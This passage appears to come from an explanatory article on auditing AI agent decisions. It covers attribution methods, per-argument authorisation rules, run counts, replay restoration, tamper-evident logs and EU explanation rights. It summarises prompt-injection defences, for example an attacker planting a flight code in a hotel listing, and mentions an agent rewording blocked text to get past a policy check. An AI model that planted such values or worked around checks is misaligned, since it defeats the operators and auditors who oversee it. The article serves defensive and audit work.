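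The invalid share was 2.7 percentage points higher than with shuffled labels when averaged over contexts with different amounts of evidence, but this excess disappeared near the full context (−0.4 points). The interactions therefore describe what happens when evidence is missing, and we can learn little from them about an agent that has all the evidence.

The excess may also have little to do with authorisation. Invalid evidence, by definition, suggests a competing value, and competing values tend to affect a model's scores regardless of their source. Invalid evidence was involved in 34.5% of the interaction strength, slightly less than the 36.3% for other evidence that played a similar competing role. The measure also does not distinguish effects that help the correct answer from those that harm it.

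The interaction measure wasn't the best predictor of behaviour either. It predicted which actions would differ between the mixed and clean contexts with an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.849 for the size of the change in the target's score. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.868, so the interactions added a little.

All of these results except the source-label test depend on people's judgements about what the rules allowed each piece of evidence to determine. Liao and colleagues labelled the full set themselves, and three outside annotators independently relabelled 300 targets with eight pieces of evidence each. Although the annotators had written instructions and the tasks were short and constructed, all three chose the same label for only 67.1% of the 2,400 pairs. On the simpler question of whether a piece of evidence was invalid, agreement was 85.4%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63.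 The annotators' consensus matched the original labels 78.9% of the time. Using the consensus labels didn't change the overall pattern of interactions, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with missing evidence.

### Rules for each part of an action

Attribution can provide evidence that a tool result influenced an agent's choice of recipient, but determining whether that influence was authorised requires a separate rule about which sources may determine which parts of an action. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a general set of rules, the "Chain of Command", which gives each instruction an authority level and covers how agents should handle incomplete requests. But an account number isn't an instruction, so an application needs more specific rules about where such values may come from.

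In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) set these rules separately for each argument. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient. Each source has a trust level, and each argument has a minimum level that depends on its role. A value derived from several sources gets the lowest of their levels, so an agent can't make an untrusted address acceptable by combining it with the user's words.

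A rule that every recipient must come directly from the user would block the harmless transfer to Alice. Fan and colleagues allow exceptions through approved procedures. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, instead restrict which tools may supply each sensitive value. When a user asks for a flight and a hotel, for example, the flight code must come from the flight search. If an attacker plants a flight code in a hotel listing, the check rejects a booking with that code. A model writes these rules from the user's request and the list of tools before it sees any outside text, so a planted instruction can't influence them. The method doesn't cover attacks that corrupt the permitted source itself.

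Even an uncorrupted source can supply the wrong value. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory, a trusted source. In 50 such cases, a check on sources alone accepted every wrong value. Requiring each value to appear word for word in the user's request stopped all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate requests, because the user had written something like "my manager" instead of an address.

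Ameur and colleagues' own check looks up such phrases in a directory compiled by hand. It stopped all 50 wrong values and accepted all 50 legitimate requests, but the researchers had given it a statement of what each user intended. It accepted only 14 of another 30 legitimate requests, which tested whether it could identify the right online service.

Even when a rule is in the agent's prompt, compliance still needs to be checked. In Liao and colleagues' tests, an explicit rule about permitted sources reduced errors with untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek's stayed at about 28%. The check is also needed when a model can tell its sources apart. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read markers of the source from the internal states of four models with 97.5%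 to 100% accuracy, but says this isn't evidence of a correct decision about authorisation.

Users also sometimes give a criterion for choosing a value instead of the value itself. If a user asks for the cheapest flight, every flight in the search results has a permitted source, but only one is the flight they asked for. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) handles such cases by taking the criterion from the user's request, applying it to the results again and checking that the agent chose the same item. The paper also notes that authorising an argument doesn't show that the user requested the action's effect. If a user asked only whether Alice's account number was on file, a transfer to her would be unauthorised even if the name and number in it both had permitted sources.

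## What should an audit of an agent's decision measure and report?

These methods give several different results for the same refund by the toy refund agent. The complaint adds 4 to the agent's score, the memory adds 3 and the policy note adds 2, for a total of 9 against a threshold of 5.

| Measure | Complaint | Memory | Policy note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the decision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the margin | 4 | 3 | 2 |
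| Integrated gradients, from an empty context | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain when revealed in this order | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping set | With either other part | With either other part | With either other part |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

All of these results are correct, so the auditor has to decide what to ask before choosing a method. The company can use leave-one-out to check whether deleting the memory would have stopped the refund (it wouldn't have), and the flipping sets to find out what would have stopped it (removing two parts). It can't learn either of these from the Shapley values.

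"The memory caused the refund" is too vague for an audit report. The auditor could instead write that the agent would still have issued the refund if only the memory had been removed, but not if both the memory and the complaint had been removed.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method also depends on what the auditor can access, since some methods need the model's weights and others need only its outputs or a log of the run.

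| Audit question | Method | Access needed | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pushes the model towards this tool over that one? | Gradient of the margin | Weights | Small changes to these parts would move the margin most |
| How does the change from a baseline divide among the parts? | Integrated gradients | Weights | These shares add up to the change from the stated baseline |
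| Would the agent have acted differently without this part? | Leave-one-out | Outputs | Removing the part changed the rate of the action by this much |
| What would have prevented the action? | Search for flipping sets | Outputs | Removing these parts together changed the choice, and no smaller set did |
| How much does each part add across many combinations? | Shapley values | Outputs | This is the part's average contribution, for a stated target and a stated way of removing parts |
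| Does this internal state affect the choice? | Activation patching | Weights | Changing the state changed the choice on the tested prompts |
| When did the outcome become likely? | Resampling | Outputs and a restorable run | The odds changed by this much between two steps |
| Which rule did the agent break? | Reading the trajectory | A log | The record shows a violation at this step |

When token probabilities are available, leave-one-out on eight context parts takes only nine evaluations of the recorded tool call. But these evaluations measure each part's effect only at the step that made the call. If a removed message also influenced earlier steps, the auditor has to rerun the agent from the point where it first read that message.

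An auditor can start with the log, pick out the parts that could have affected the choice, and remove them one at a time. If no single removal changes the choice, the auditor should try removing pairs before concluding that none of the parts mattered.

### How many runs an audit takes

If an agent samples its tokens, the auditor has to run every version of the context repeatedly. The table shows the total for 30 runs per version.

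| Measurement | Runs with 8 parts | Runs with 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 270 | 630 |
| Leave-one-out and every pair | 1,110 | 6,330 |
| Exact Shapley values | 7,680 | About 31 million |

Estimating the Shapley values from 100 random orders, with one run at each stage, takes 900 runs for 8 parts and 2,100 runs for 20 parts. Each estimate then has a standard error of at most 0.1.

Thirty runs per version is not many. If an agent takes an action at a rate $p$, the standard error of the rate measured over $n$ runs is

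$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate near one half, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points either way. Leave-one-out subtracts one such rate from another, so its interval extends about 14 points either way with 100 runs per version and 25 points with 30. The audit with 270 runs could easily miss a message that lowered the refund rate by 20 points. Measuring every difference to within 10 points takes about 190 runs per version, or 1,700 in all.

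Exact Shapley values are more precise for the same number of runs per version, because each score combines results from every version. With eight parts, there are 256 versions and the standard error is at most about 0.025. The extra precision doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what removing one part would have done.

The formula breaks down when the choice never changes, because it then gives an error of zero. The largest rate of change that is still plausible at the 95% level is

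$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the decision doesn't change in any of 100 runs, the true rate of change could still be about 3%. If the agent handles 10,000 similar cases a month, that would be about 300 changed decisions. With no changes in 30 runs, the rate could be almost 10%.

Testing many parts also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests eight irrelevant parts at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about a third, assuming the tests are independent. Repeating the test for the highest-scoring part on fresh runs guards against this.

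### Restoring the moment of the decision

These calculations assume that each rerun starts from the situation the agent actually faced. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure whether this is true. Before an auditor claims that an agent acted at a given step because of something in its history, they want the auditor to restore the agent to that step, change only what the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. They object to labels based on a finished transcript, because a reader can't tell what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it.

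They suggest four kinds of change to the history: correcting its errors, attributing the same text to a different source, replacing it with harmless text of the same length, and inserting a new error. Comparing these changes can rule out rival explanations. For example, if harmless text of the same length does as much damage as the original, the length of the history is a better explanation than its errors. The source can also matter. In an experiment they cite, moving a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning to a user, tool or memory message raised the rate at which the model explicitly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

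Editing the history while keeping everything else fixed measures only the direct effect of what the agent reads. If the agent has already paid the wrong account, a corrected history will conflict with the bank's records. To measure the full effect of the error, the auditor has to restart the run before the payment or correct both the history and the records.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want each study to report a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when the history is unchanged. For a claim about one exact run, the restored agent must repeat the same sequence of events, but for a claim about how often something happens, the restored runs need only produce the same distribution of outcomes, within a margin fixed in advance. They found no such measurement reported for any of the earlier methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay.

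Their own test shows how a restoration can fail unnoticed. They used a simulated environment in which tools failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, so the model's randomness couldn't affect the results. They saved and restored snapshots of 24 states and confirmed that the restored data were identical to the originals. The table shows the number of states, out of 24, in which the continuations differed.

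| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the original run | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copy with the original run, after also restoring the position in the random sequence | 0 | 0 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, with the original run | 0 | 0 |

The "random" tool failures came from a sequence of numbers determined by a starting value, or seed. The original run had already used part of the sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't include this position, so the restored copies started at a different point from the original run. They all started at the same point as one another, so their tool failures were identical. An auditor who checked only whether the copies agreed would have wrongly concluded that the restoration worked.

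The program retried failed calls, so the final result of the task was the same in every comparison, and a check of the outcome alone would also have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences would change a language model's choices. Finding no differences in 24 states doesn't prove that restoration is perfect, because the usual 95% interval still allows differences in up to 14% of states.

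In a second environment, restoring the database files had no effect at first because the software kept using a copy in memory. The software gave no error message, and only a check of the restored data revealed the problem.

When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests with the same seed, a model on another company's servers reproduced none of four responses, while a model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34. Four responses is a tiny sample, but an auditor who got a similar result could only make claims about how often an agent makes a given choice.

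### What an agent has to log

An auditor can restore a state only if the operator saved it or recorded enough to rebuild it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should design agents so that an auditor can later establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy.

A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval for refunds, but the log has no field for approvals. An auditor then can't tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, so the correct finding is "undecidable".

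Logs also need to include actions that didn't go through. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and gets human approval on its second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check.

Together with the requirements for replay, this suggests keeping the following records.

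| Record | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| The full text the model read, including tool descriptions and formatting templates | Remove or replace parts of the context |
| The model version, decoding settings and output, with token probabilities if available | Rerun the same agent and measure margins |
| The arguments and full result of every tool call | Follow a value through the run |
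| Snapshots of files, databases and running processes, including positions in random sequences | Restore the state before a decision |
| Retries, blocked actions, approvals and tasks passed between agents | Check whether the agent followed the rules |
| The source of each piece of text, and the rules on what it may determine | Check authorisation separately from influence |
| A signature and a link to the previous entry | Detect later changes to the log |

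The link in the last row is usually a hash, a short code computed from the data. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. A digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without trusting the company's own system.

Keeping such a log need not slow an agent much. Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, linked record. Nian and colleagues report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Each record includes the tool's name, arguments, output and time, along with the policy decision. These fields help an auditor check whether the agent followed the rules, but they aren't enough to restore the agent to an earlier state. The records are also more reliable about which program made a call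 than about who originally delegated the task.

Reconstructing a missing log is much harder. One method hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an auditor can identify which agent wrote each passage. After the researchers removed all the agents' names, its attribution rate was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. To avoid the problem, *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) proposes that the system issue a certificate for each action at the time of the decision, with the evidence needed for replay.

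A complete log of a customer-service agent contains a lot of personal information. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on what operators may collect, keep or redact, so an operator may be unable to settle some questions.

### Reading the trajectory or testing it

If the operator kept a log but no restorable state, an auditor can still check the trajectory for broken rules. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that this diagnoses an agent's failures better than attribution does. They used a judge model to label 50 runs by an airline customer-service agent under six headings, such as choosing the right tool and recovering from errors. Failed and successful runs differed most clearly in keeping track of the facts, where the model flagged violations in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones.

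These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs and six headings to compare, some of the difference could be chance. On a second benchmark, the judge found wrong tool choices only in failed runs, but just two runs had succeeded.

To compare this approach with attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict success from the judge's labels and used SHAP to score the headings. Correct tool use scored 0.415, almost as much as keeping track of the facts (0.422). Yet the judge found incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%). The SHAP scores are averages of absolute values, so they don't show whether a violation made success more or less likely.

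The comparison shows that SHAP scores for a set of labels can't locate the mistake in a particular run. It doesn't test the attribution methods that an auditor would apply to a single tool call, such as removing a message and rerunning the agent. The judge's labels also don't establish causes. An agent might lose track of the facts because an earlier tool call had already gone wrong, and the run might then fail even if the agent's notes were corrected.

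Counting labels across many runs can also mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the malicious content had arrived through a service's response in 84.9% of the unsafe actions, but 84.6% of all the tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and the risky behaviour, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.15 for service responses compared with local files, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data don't show that either is more dangerous.

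### What the report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that divides credit for a prediction among its inputs. The table applies it to an audit of a real agent's refund decision.

| Checklist item | What the auditor would report |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The model version, and whether the target is the refund rate or the margin over a named alternative |
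| Features | Whether the parts are messages, sentences or tokens |
| Baseline | What the auditor compared the actual context with |
| Meaning of absence | Whether the auditor deleted a part or replaced it, and with what |
| Sampling design | Which combinations or orders of parts the auditor tested |
| Axioms | For example, whether the scores have to add up to the total effect |
| Approximation and randomness | The number of runs, the seeds and the confidence intervals |
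| Sanity check | Whether the scores change when someone randomises the model's weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Whether the scores predict the effect of new removals, and whether they stay similar when the auditor repeats the test |
| Known failure modes | For example, overdetermination, saturation or a history that no longer makes sense after a removal |

An auditor without access to the weights can't randomise them. A weaker substitute is to add an irrelevant message to the context and check that its attribution score is close to zero.

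The checklist covers attribution for single predictions, and Sarpong and Commey describe attribution for large language models as an open problem. Someone auditing an agent should also report how well restored runs matched the original, whether the agent redid its later steps after each change, and what the rules authorised.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output, use the same features and treat missing features the same way. The auditor should then estimate the sampling error in each. The report should describe the methods as truly disagreeing only if these checks don't explain the difference. For the toy agent, leave-one-out gives the memory 0 and the Shapley calculation gives it 1/3, but these results don't conflict because the two methods measure the memory's effect in different contexts.

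A short finding can contain most of what a reader needs. Suppose an auditor restores a real refund agent to the step before its decision and runs each version 100 times, with these invented results:

| Context | Refunds in 100 runs | Fall from the full context, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 97 | – |
| Without the memory | 95 | 2 (−3 to 7) |
| Without the memory and the complaint | 4 | 93 (88 to 98) |

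The auditor could report that removing the memory alone had no detectable effect, and that removing both the memory and the complaint stopped nearly all refunds. If the company's rules forbid using the memory, the auditor should report that separately.

### Legal duties to explain

In the European Union, people affected by an automated decision may also have a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't match that assessment.

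The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent changing that data would have changed the result.

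That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, though it doesn't make one compulsory. Leave-one-out and flipping sets fit it better than gradients or a table of Shapley values. Providing an agent's full trajectory would probably fail the requirement to be concise. The words "actually applied" count against relying on an agent's own account of its reasons, or on a stand-in model, unless someone has checked that the account or model matches what the agent does.

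A counterfactual explanation limited to personal data can leave out things that an internal audit should include. Suppose the toy agent has only a customer's complaint, so its score is 4 and it refuses the refund. Adding either the memory or the policy note would have changed the decision. Of these two, only the memory is personal data, so the explanation would omit the policy note.

The right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, which excludes many agent actions. A company can't refuse every explanation by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's press release on the case, the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar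 issue.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated.

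The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The timeline doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right seems to apply already, but it's unclear how people can use it before the classification rules take effect.

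Article 86 seems to call for an account of the whole procedure, so an auditor would need the trajectory and the record of human approvals. If an agent screens job applications, for example, a rejected applicant would need to know whether the agent rejected the application itself or only ranked it for a recruiter, and what the main grounds were. The auditor could test whether those grounds affected the agent's output by removing parts of the application and rerunning the agent, but would need the record of approvals to find out what the recruiter did with that output.
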